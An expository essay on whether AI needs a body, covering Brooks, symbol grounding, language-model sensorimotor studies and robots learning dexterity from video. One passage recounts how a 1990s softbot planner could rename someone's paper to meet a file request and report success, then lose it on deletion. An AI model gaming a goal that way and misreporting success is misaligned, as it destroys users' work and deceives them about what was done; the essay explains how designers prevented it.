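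This answers the charge that Brooks' robots could not have maps, expectations or goals, but it does not show that the same approach would extend to tea for six. In 1991 Brooks believed that it would eventually account for all of human intelligence, though he called this an empirical question. So far the evidence favours Kirsh. Machines can now write, take advice and solve new problems, but these abilities came from training large networks rather than from adding layers of reflexes.

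Kirsh had also allowed for this outcome. He wrote that a system might have concepts without containing anything an engineer could identify as a symbol, which describes a neural network better than it describes Shakey or Herbert. Brooks has moved closer to Kirsh's position. In January 2026, he wrote that a machine looking after vulnerable people will need to know what should be the same as yesterday and what is likely to change today, which Herbert could not have done with its three-second memory.

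### Situated, embodied, both or neither

Brooks defined his two main terms, situatedness and embodiment, in 1991 and still uses the same wording. A robot is situated if it deals with "the here and now of the world" rather than abstract descriptions, and the here and now directly influences what it does. A robot is embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions are "part of a dynamic with the world" and immediately affect what it senses.

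Brooks gave two reasons why embodiment matters. The first is that working with a real robot tests assumptions that researchers can leave unchecked in a simulation, such as that the robot's vision is realistic and its movements are accurate. He reported that the puzzles researchers worried about seldom came up on real robots, but that perception and movement, which had looked easy, became major obstacles. The second reason is grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they are about. He argued that symbols explained only by other symbols never acquire a meaning, and that physical experience is where the chain of explanations can stop. Language models are the obvious test of this second reason, since they learned from text.

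Specialists disagree about what counts as embodied. *Embodied AI as Science* describes a workshop where one speaker argued that even mathematics is embodied, because it ultimately rests on bodily experience. Another participant then argued that an air traffic controller's work is situated but not embodied, because it hardly involves the body.

Brooks illustrates his own distinction with one example for each combination:

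| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Not situated** | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot that someone throws into the air, which senses its own rotation and moves its limbs to cancel it before landing in a net |
| **Situated** | A talking robot face that watches and listens to a person and responds with suitable words, tone and expressions | Robust.AI's cart, Carter, which avoids people and obstacles and lets a worker steer it with a light touch, however heavy its load |

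The program is the simplest case because it returns 6 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 regardless of what is happening in the room. The thrown robot has to deal with its own mass and motion, but it would behave the same way in any room. The face has to keep up with a particular person from moment to moment, but it never pushes or lifts anything. Carter has to manage its own body and respond to people, because people in its building may walk in front of it or grab it anywhere.

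The face is a doubtful case under the 1991 definition. If it smiles and the person smiles back, its action has almost immediately changed what its cameras see. Brooks grants that it is embodied "in its presence" but excludes it because it has no physical interaction with its surroundings. In practice he now uses "embodied" to mean exchanging forces with the world. His criticism of humanoids depends on this meaning, which is narrower than his original wording.

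### The charge against robot training

In what he calls the most important sentence of his January scorecard, Brooks claims that current methods for training robots to walk and use their hands either ignore the robots' forces and inertia or try to cancel them out. He describes the resulting machines as "merely being situated, just apps with legs and arms".

He has in mind jobs such as helping a frail person at home. A robot that opens a door for someone also has to control the door's momentum, so that it closes safely and quietly. If the person reaches out to keep from falling, the robot has to adjust as they lean on it. A camera can show where the door and the person are, but it does not measure how hard either is pushing.

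This goes too far as a description of how robots learn to walk. Developers usually train walking in simulators that model masses, forces and friction, and a robot that didn't account for its own inertia would fall over. The criticism applies better to robots that learn to use their hands by watching video, which doesn't record force.

Brooks also describes a case in which ignoring these forces may be fine. When a robot picks up a parcel with a suction cup, its software chooses the cup and the angle of approach, and the suction and soft plastic then adapt to the parcel's shape without further control. He thinks a gripper like this might even learn its job from images alone. But he thinks designing a humanoid hand to handle forces this way would defeat its purpose, because the great advantage of such a hand is that it can adapt to almost anything.

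### Robots made of software

If a machine can be situated without being embodied, AI researchers may not need robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993) called robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. He proposed building agents to work inside operating systems and databases, which are real environments that people use every day, and where experiments cost far less than they do with robots.

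Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe an agent of this kind, which they named Rodney. A softbot, or software robot, acts by giving commands to a computer. Some commands change things, such as moving a file, while others work as senses, such as listing the files in a folder. A user could ask Rodney to watch a bulletin board for posts containing the word "bicycle", or to compress every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week.

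The softbot Rodney had incomplete information about its world, and other people kept changing that world by logging in and out and by renaming or deleting files. It therefore had to keep checking, much as Herbert did, but unlike Herbert it had explicit goals and made plans. Its designers also had to stop it from reaching goals in foolish ways. If a user asked for the file called "core-dump", a simple planner could rename somebody's paper "core-dump" and report success. If the next step was to delete the file, the paper would be lost. Etzioni and his colleagues solved this by marking some goals as requests for information, which the softbot had to meet without changing the thing it was asked about.

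The software agent Rodney was situated by Brooks' definition but had no body. Today's software agents have the same basic arrangement. A language model issues commands, reads the output and tries again if something fails. The best agents complete work that takes professional programmers hours. Etzioni was right that a machine can be useful and capable without a body, and that software is a good place to develop such a machine.

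He was less right about how to build it. His team wrote out the conditions and effects of more than forty commands by hand, while today's agents learn what commands do from text and practice. But they foresaw that a softbot would need to read, because much of what it had to know was in manuals written for people.

Etzioni's success does not extend to robots. He and his colleagues recommended software partly because it let them avoid problems they called "thorny, but peripheral", including noisy sensors and the shapes of objects. Although peripheral to managing files, these problems are central to clearing a table. If an agent never has to solve them, its skill at programming, however great, doesn't show whether they are easy.

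### Evolution and Moravec's paradox

Brooks' best-known argument for starting with simple robots, in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), is based on how long different stages of evolution took. He gives similar reasoning in the 1990 paper, with dates. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago and insects 450 million years ago. Humans took roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago and have been writing for less than 5,000 years.

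The argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution needed billions of years to produce animals that could move around, sense their surroundings and survive, and very little more to add language and reasoning.
2. The time evolution took over an ability is a guide to how hard that ability is.
3. Therefore, language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can sense and act.

The second premise is the weak one. Reasoning may have evolved late only because it brought no advantage earlier. By Brooks' own dates, nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years passed before the first fish, so most of that time did not go into perception and movement either. Animals still had hundreds of millions of years to improve their senses and limbs, compared with a few million for people, so the contrast holds in a weaker form.

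Brooks considered a rival explanation, that symbols were the crucial invention and progress sped up once they had evolved. If so, AI researchers could skip the early stages and work on symbols directly. He replied that mobile robots based on symbols had performed worse than his own. This was a fair point about robots, but it left open whether symbols might be enough for a machine that never had to move. Kirsh suggested that the acceleration came from language, which lets people pass on what they learn much faster than they could through genes. Human abilities may therefore have grown quickly because people could teach one another, not because reasoning is simple.

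Since then, AI has mastered much of mathematics but still cannot do housework. Computers have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that nobody had demonstrated a home robot that could get around a cluttered house with even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe near children. Children of three or four can use staircases in houses they have never visited before.

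This supports only part of Brooks' conclusion. Recent history fits very well with his claim that sensing and acting are harder to build than reasoning. But he also called them "a necessary basis" for higher intellect, which implies that engineers would have to build them first, and they did not. Brooks could reply that language models relied on this basis indirectly, by learning from people who had bodies. That might save his account of where intelligence originally came from, but not his advice to AI researchers, because learning from people turned out to be a quicker route to mathematics than starting with insect-level intelligence.

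In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Stanford Cart, observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had far longer to refine the skills that people find effortless.

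*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* calls the evidence for the paradox flaky. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers tend to consider only the problems that interest them, which leaves out the endless tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is. A pattern in the remaining tasks may come partly from how researchers chose them.

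This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, or to use it to predict how hard a new task will be. It matters less for housework, which nobody chose as an example to make computers look bad, and which companies have strong commercial reasons to automate. Even so, the paradox can't be used to predict when housework will be automated. Recognising a cat is another ancient skill that people find effortless, and computers were poor at it for half a century before deep learning made it routine within a few years.

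## Whether a system trained on text needs experience of the world

Brooks argued in the early 1990s that symbols get their meaning only from physical experience, which implies that a machine trained only on text should be poor at using language. Language models use language well enough to make that hard to believe. The debate has continued, partly because people disagree about what a machine would need physical experience for.

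### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asked how the symbols in a program could have a meaning of their own, and not just the meaning that people read into them.

In Harnad's example, someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, and the learner never reaches anything they understand. Harnad thought an adult might just manage it, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar with the help of their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, which is closer to the position of a program that has only symbols.

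Harnad wanted to build meaning up from the senses. A machine would keep copies of what its sensors received, which would let it tell two horses apart. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, so that it could attach the word "horse" to the right animals. Once it had learned some words this way, it could learn others from descriptions that used them. For example, a machine that could recognise horses and stripes could learn what a zebra is by being told that it is a horse with stripes.

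Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features, so his criticism less obviously applies to language models, which are also neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he was criticising only symbolic AI, in which programs handle symbols by explicit rules. But Harnad's networks would have learned from the senses, whereas a language model learns from text, so its training data still resembles the dictionary even if its inner workings do not.

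### Turing's two routes

Alan Turing had considered the same choice in *Intelligent Machinery*, written in 1948 but not published until 1970. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* (written in 2011 and posted in September 2025), Brooks says that paper is more important to him than Turing's famous 1950 paper.

One way Turing considered building a thinking machine was to replace every part of a person with machinery. He imagined cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, all controlled from a distance by an enormous computer. To find things out for itself, the machine "should be allowed to roam the countryside", though Turing warned of serious danger to ordinary citizens. Even then, it would have no contact with "food, sex, sport" and much else that interests people. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical.

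Turing therefore proposed starting with a brain that had more or less no body, and listed five things it could work on: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Brooks says this list set, or at least predicted, much of AI's early direction. It also fairly describes what AI now does best. Turing had doubts about learning languages, because he thought it would depend too much on sense organs and movement.

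Turing also wrote that people learn mostly from the culture around them, a process he called cultural search. Brooks took this as support for building robots that interact with people. A language model gets some of the same benefit without a body by learning from what people have written.

### What Brooks concedes

In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks concedes that language models learned to use language fluently and answer general questions without experience of the world. He calls them "self-contained language machines" and refers to grounding as something researchers had believed to be a problem. He thus gives up, for fluent use of language, one of his two original reasons for insisting that AI systems have bodies.

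Brooks concedes no more than that. In the same passage, he complains of the models' "rabid confabulations", meaning the things they make up. He also says that engineers have found ways to extract similarities between words "without knowing meanings". A model might place "orange" close to "red" as a color but far from it as a fruit, and he does not count this as knowing what either word means. His main argument in the essay is that success with language will not carry over to the use of hands.

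A machine might need experience of the world to mean anything by its words, to reason well, or to act physically. Brooks has accepted only that a machine can write fluently without such experience.

### Whether words can have meaning without the world

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case that text is not enough, in a 2020 paper. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) summarises their view of meaning, and the argument runs as follows:

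1. Meaning is a relation between a piece of language and what somebody intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from the form of language, that is, from which words occur and in what order.
3. Form alone does not reveal what the words relate to.
4. Therefore, a model that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of them. It might pass for that person in small talk. But if the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, because it has never come across a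 bear or a stick. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes their argument as the claim that more complicated questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was.

This was wrong as a prediction about language models. Chatbots give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear, and to much harder ones. But the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while language models are trained on text that includes many descriptions of bears and sticks.

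The conclusion about meaning holds, but only because of how the first premise defines meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that a system that handles only form fails to understand meaning by definition. No level of performance could change that, so *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns researchers not to cite the argument as a finding about how well particular models work. It describes a paper that used the argument to justify a new training technique, even though the improved model still learned from form alone.

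The third premise is easier to dispute, because people write about the world and the patterns in their writing depend partly on how the world is. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts this but describes it as borrowing. People connected their words to the world through their senses and their dealings with one another, and a language model uses those connections without having made them itself. On this account, a model succeeds where people have written about a subject often, consistently and accurately.

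This claim is more useful than Bender and Koller's because researchers can test it. If it is true, models should do worst on the parts of experience that people rarely put into words.

Adding images also changes the argument, since a model that learns from pictures no longer learns from language alone. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* concludes that Bender and Koller gave researchers a good reason to add such data, but not a fatal objection to this kind of AI. The leading models now accept images, so few of them are limited to language as the octopus is. They still lack embodiment in Brooks' sense, because looking at a photograph does not let a model push anything and see what happens.

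### Whether thinking requires senses

Many critics go from meaning to thought. They argue that language models have no senses, that genuine thought requires senses, and that language models therefore cannot think. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the claim that thought requires senses:

1. People can conceive of a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. It might judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
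2. If people can conceive of something, it is possible unless there is a particular reason why it is not.
3. No good reason has turned up in this case. The evidence suggests that some thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the surroundings, but not that all of them do.
4. Therefore, thought does not require senses.

The concept of red, for instance, plausibly includes something sensory. It is much harder to show that the concept of two does.

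Readers who distrust thought experiments will reject step 2, because many things people have conceived of turned out to be impossible. Chalmers admits that his arguments are "far from conclusive", and that scientists might discover some hidden feature of all thinking that depends on the senses. His conclusion implies that a machine without senses could think, but not that learning to predict text produces one that does. He says he is not arguing that language models think.

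He grants that a pure thinker would miss a good deal, such as the full meaning of "red", "painful" or "loud", and how to ride a bicycle. Language would make up for some of this. If it could read, it could think about Barack Obama, much as people think about public figures they have never met. But with colours, it would be like Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can answer many questions about red without knowing what it looks like.

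Mary's case suggests that a lack of experience may do little harm to a machine's answers. Chalmers mentions that GPT-4 had a text-only version and one that also took images. Their scores on standardised tests such as law school exams were usually equal or very close. He expects that a powerful model would do just as well on written questions if it received all the information in its training pictures as text instead.

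The recent results in mathematics also support him on reasoning. Today's leading models train on images as well as text, but photographs seem unlikely to help with a proof about prime numbers. Reasoning about physical scenes may be different, since the models often make mistakes about depth and position.

### How much text leaves out

Yann LeCun thinks the trouble with text is how little of the world it contains. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that language models' knowledge "begins and ends with more words" and that their common sense is "skin deep". LeCun put numbers on the argument in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman:

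1. A large language model learns from about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need about 170,000 years to read that much.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 20 million bytes a second.
3. The child has therefore received far more data through the eyes than the model has from text.
4. Most of what people know about the physical world comes from observing it and acting in it, so a system that learns only from text will never reach human-level intelligence.

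The child's total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

which is more than 50 times the model's.

This comparison is weak because it counts bytes rather than knowledge. What a child sees changes little from moment to moment, so most of those bytes repeat earlier ones. Text is much more condensed. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop ordinary common sense. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people born with little or no sight can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. But blind people still have touch, hearing and movement, so this evidence counts against the special importance of sight, not against the importance of having senses at all.

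LeCun is more persuasive about how efficiently people learn. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Having a body and senses may well be why children need so little. But a developer who already has the text doesn't need a model to learn as efficiently as a child. The comparison gives LeCun a good reason for his search for systems that learn from video, but it doesn't establish that text lacks anything a model needs.

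### Comparing models with people

Xu and colleagues tested what text leaves out by having models fill in questionnaires that thousands of people had already completed. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated some 4,400 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six measured how much people experience it through each of the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with the hands, feet, mouth, torso or head. For "flower", the models rated how much people experience it by smell and, separately, through actions with the torso.

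The models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked them how much humans experience each thing.

GPT-4 ranked the words by pleasantness in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was lower for touch (0.76) and for actions with the hands and arms (0.66). Because people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues compared the models with individuals too. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no good evidence that a model agreed with individuals less than individuals agreed with each other.

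| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The borrowing account predicts this pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe their movements less often than what they see or feel, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

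They also looked at the effect of training on images. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images too. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely connected with vision. How closely a scale was connected with vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

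Training on images is a plausible cause of the improvement, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in ways that the companies have not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images cannot be the only way to improve. Gemini was also trained on video, but it did not obviously learn about movement from it. On one standardised measure, Gemini was further than PaLM from the human benchmark on three of the five movement scales. Both models date from 2023, and current models may do better.

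A later experiment suggests that words and numbers can close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings. They then checked whether the model arranged words as people do. One way to do this, which Xu and colleagues also used, is to calculate the distance between every pair of words:

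distance between *a* and *b* = √( Σ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)² )

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the two words' ratings on scale *k*, and the sum covers all the scales. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance are included. Researchers then compare the model's distances with people's.

The correlation between the two sets of distances rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after the extra training. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words, so the model had not simply memorised a list. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's agreement with people about movement, from 0.105 to 0.345.

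The extra training gave GPT-4o-mini ratings, but no new experience of seeing, touching or moving things. Either the model already had much of this information and the training taught it to report it, or the ratings supplied what was missing. Part of the gain may be skill at this questionnaire, because training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less. The experiment also weakens the case for images, because GPT-4o-mini accepts pictures, yet before the extra training its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

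Models still differ from people when nobody tells them which qualities to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For a word like "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Compared with people, the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions or other inner states.

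The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared how often each category came up for each word. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably better. But when the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 given scales, the best reached 0.76 against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did perform better.

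So the models can supply much of this information when asked, but unlike people, they rarely include it unprompted. This may be because they have no body or feelings to draw on. It may also be because developers train chatbots to give informative answers, which could favour definitions over memories of a concert. Chlapanis and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

### Knowing about an action and doing it

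None of these tests measures physical skill. A person who can't juggle can still correctly rate juggling as something people do with their hands.

Knowledge from text may still help a robot, which could plausibly use it to work out that cups are usually in the kitchen, or that it should open the cupboard before reaching inside. Chalmers describes studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained only on text arranged colours and directions in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. He adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt what a text-only model has learned, with brief further training, for a system that controls a body.

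How hard a robot should squeeze a cup depends on how heavy and slippery the cup is, which the robot has to sense while holding it. Nobody in the dispute denies that a robot needs sensors while it works, but they disagree about whether it must also have learned from touch and force beforehand, or can learn enough by watching people.

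## Touch, and whether robots can learn dexterity from video

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, however many billions of dollars investors spend on training them, because the companies are training them on the wrong data. Dexterity here means skilled handling of varied objects, with hands or whatever a robot has in their place.

Brooks mainly criticized Figure and Tesla. Figure had just announced that it would teach its humanoids new skills from everyday video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. It reasoned that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so the knowledge should transfer directly. Tesla had been using motion-capture suits and teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot. According to a press report Brooks cites, Tesla had switched to filming workers who wore helmets and backpacks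 with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up.

### Why Brooks expects video to fail

His argument runs as follows:

1. Humanoid makers promise a machine that can take over any manual job without anyone reorganising the work. To keep that promise, their robots must handle objects about as well as people do.
2. People's dexterity depends on touch and on sensing force.
3. Learning from large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture these signals, store them and play them back. Nobody has developed the equivalent for touch.
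4. Video shows how hands move, but it does not record what they feel or how hard they press.
5. Therefore, companies that rely on video are collecting the wrong data, and their robots will not become dexterous.

Brooks takes the first premise from the companies themselves, and the history of robot hands explains why he thinks it commits them to so much. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm and hand picking up and stacking blocks. Engineers developed the parallel gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common robot hand. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common, and shippers now use soft packaging that suits them. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says nobody has made one strong and durable enough for industry.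 Grippers and suction cups are enough for a company that sells special-purpose machines, but a company that promises to replace people in any job needs better hands.

Velagapudi of Agility Robotics objected that a robot could be worth buying even with much less than human dexterity. A reader of the essay asked whether humanoids that worked at a half or a third of human speed might still be useful because they could work around the clock. Brooks answered that he was not talking about speed, and that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." This is a much stronger claim than saying that humanoids will fall short of people, and it is much easier to test.

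The third premise extends Brooks' argument about the front ends that engineers built for speech, images and text. A telephone transmits enough of a voice for a listener to understand it, and a photograph captures enough of a scene for a viewer to recognize it, but people have no comparable way to send each other the feel of a fabric.

Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that a robot can't get the information it needs from pictures, a premise Brooks does not list. People get much of this information by touch, but a machine might get it another way. One reader pointed out that sceptics had said much the same about language models before the models became fluent, but doubted that the comparison would help the humanoid companies much, because there is no internet-sized collection of skilled hand movements to learn from.

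### What human hands feel

Brooks supports the second premise with fifty years of research on human touch. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they respond to a change and how large a patch of skin they cover.

Different nerve endings in the skin detect different kinds of touch. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation, which lets people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, detect other vibrations, and Ruffini endings detect stretching. Biologists have now found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. Sensors in muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and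 how hard it is pulling. People also judge by eye what an object is made of and predict the force they will need, then quickly correct themselves if they guessed wrong.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised and the task takes about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, then goes back to straighten the matches in the box and fumbles to turn one the right way round. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

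The videos are good evidence that people depend on their fingertips, but much weaker evidence about machines. Oliver, a robotics researcher who agreed with the essay's overall conclusion, explained why in a comment. The woman had never handled anything without touch before, yet she found a new way to light a match in about 20 seconds. He expected that with practice she would do about as well as she had with touch. His own group had built a robot hand that manipulates objects robustly without any sensing, because it is made of materials that yield on contact.

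Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who manages basic daily tasks and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity was very different from what factory work or nursing requires. His example was reaching into a bag he can't see into, telling several objects apart by feel and pulling out the one he wants. This is a better argument than the match example, because sight can't easily substitute for touch inside a bag. A camera on a robot's wrist could go into the bag, but it would have little light and the lining would get in the way.

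Brooks does not insist that robots copy human skin. When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other sensors, he said he had no objection to any of them. His claim was only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough.

### Fifteen household challenges

To show how much dexterity everyday life demands, Brooks pointed to a list by Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* challenged robot makers to complete fifteen household tasks and offered medals to the winners. Brooks wrote that any eight-year-old could do them all, and that it would be easy to think of thirty more that had little in common with them.

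Holson had chosen the tasks to expose four weaknesses of current robots. The robots had no force feedback at the wrist and no sense of touch, and their operators could do little more with the fingers than open and close them. Judging from videos, they were accurate only to 1–3 centimetres. Folding towels needs none of the missing abilities, which is why robots had become good at it. Brooks quoted this analysis at length and agreed with all of it.

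| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob and go through | The same with a self-closing door and a lever handle | Pull open a self-closing door and go through |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, fastening a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Pick the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
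| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

The robot had to work by itself, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The woman with numb fingertips would have passed a match-lighting event under that time limit.

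Holson thought the dress shirt task was three to ten years away, because buttons are difficult and it is hard to build a strong hand small enough to fit down a sleeve. He had once programmed a robot to get through a self-closing pull door, but the robot took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

### What Physical Intelligence's robots did

Three months later, robots had done most of the tasks on the list. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, which Physical Intelligence published on December 22, 2025, describes how the company adapted its existing system, π0.6, to them. π0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. It had already trained on data from robots doing a wide variety of other tasks.

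A person teleoperated the robot through each new task hundreds of times. The company then trained the model further to produce similar movements when it received similar images. Most tasks required less than nine hours of data, and turning a sock inside out required about eight. The robots had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no force sensors. Physical Intelligence says this was not a focused research project and that it did not do everything it could to make the robots reliable.

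Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* puts the company's total at 11 of the 15 tasks. That figure appears to include the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool. The company did not count it as a success because Holson had ruled out tools. The other ten were the self-closing pull door, the T-shirt, the inside-out sock, the dog-waste bag and all the tasks in the tool and wet-work events. Other teams had done two of the remaining tasks. IHMC Robotics' robot went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics' robot rolled up socks. The dress shirt was physically impossible for Physical Intelligence's robot because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

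Parts of the tasks were easier than Holson had intended. He wanted the robot to find the right key after someone dropped the keys into its hand, without putting them down. The company had its robot pick up the key from a table. It also bolted the robot in place for several tasks, although it argues that a moving base would not have made these harder.

The robots succeeded on average in 52 percent of attempts. Average task progress, meaning how much of a task the robot completed, was 72 percent. If a successful attempt counts as 100 percent progress, the failed ones must have got about 42 percent of the way:

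(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

So a typical failure was not a near miss. If its failures were independent, a robot with a 52 percent chance at each of three chores would complete all three only about one time in seven, which is far too unreliable for a home. But a robot that succeeds half the time has learned something, whereas Brooks had said that robots trained this way could not learn such tasks.

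The company also gave the same task-by-task training to an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robot data. The model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 percent progress. Knowing from the internet what a sponge is and how people use it was therefore almost no help without experience of controlling a robot.

This result supports Brooks on a different point. Physical Intelligence explains it as Brooks might, saying that nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company concludes that robots need data from physical activity, and that enough of it will solve the problem. Brooks agrees that robots need such data but thinks it must include touch.

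### How a camera can show force

Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed force feedback, and that handling keys and turning socks needed hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote in an explanation reproduced in the newsletter post *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. His admission is more convincing because he works with Brooks at a company that competes with the makers of general-purpose robots.

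He told Scientific American that on a visit to Physical Intelligence he learned its robots had no force sensing. He had expected the hardest challenges to last a year or a year and a half. He attributes the robots' success to a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, which lets them "see forces by seeing how everything smushes". When the gripper closes on something, its rubber pads and the object both bend. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread sinking under it.

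The physics is simple. For a springy material that is not squashed too far,

force = stiffness × distance squashed

Suppose a rubber pad has a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre. If the camera shows the pad squashed by 2 millimetres, the gripper is pressing with 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. The network only has to learn from the demonstrations how much the rubber or the bread should give, without ever calculating the force.

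The method should stop working if the pad is too stiff. By the same formula, a pad a hundred times stiffer would compress by only 0.02 millimetres under the same force, which a wrist camera would be unlikely to detect. Judging force by sight works best when the gripper or the object is soft and nothing blocks the view. Sliding a hand between a mattress and a bed frame is a harder case because the contact is hidden.

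### Which premise the results damage

The results most weaken Brooks' unstated premise that pictures cannot supply the information people get from touch. Pictures can supply enough of it for at least ten household tasks. As Brooks says, video does not record force directly, but it can record the effects of force.

They also weaken the second premise as a guide for engineers, because a machine may not need everything that people use to do the same task. People do rely on touch to spread peanut butter, and the receptor counts and the match videos are still accurate. Brooks also inferred what machines need from human abilities in 2019, when he argued that image-labelling networks needed colour constancy.

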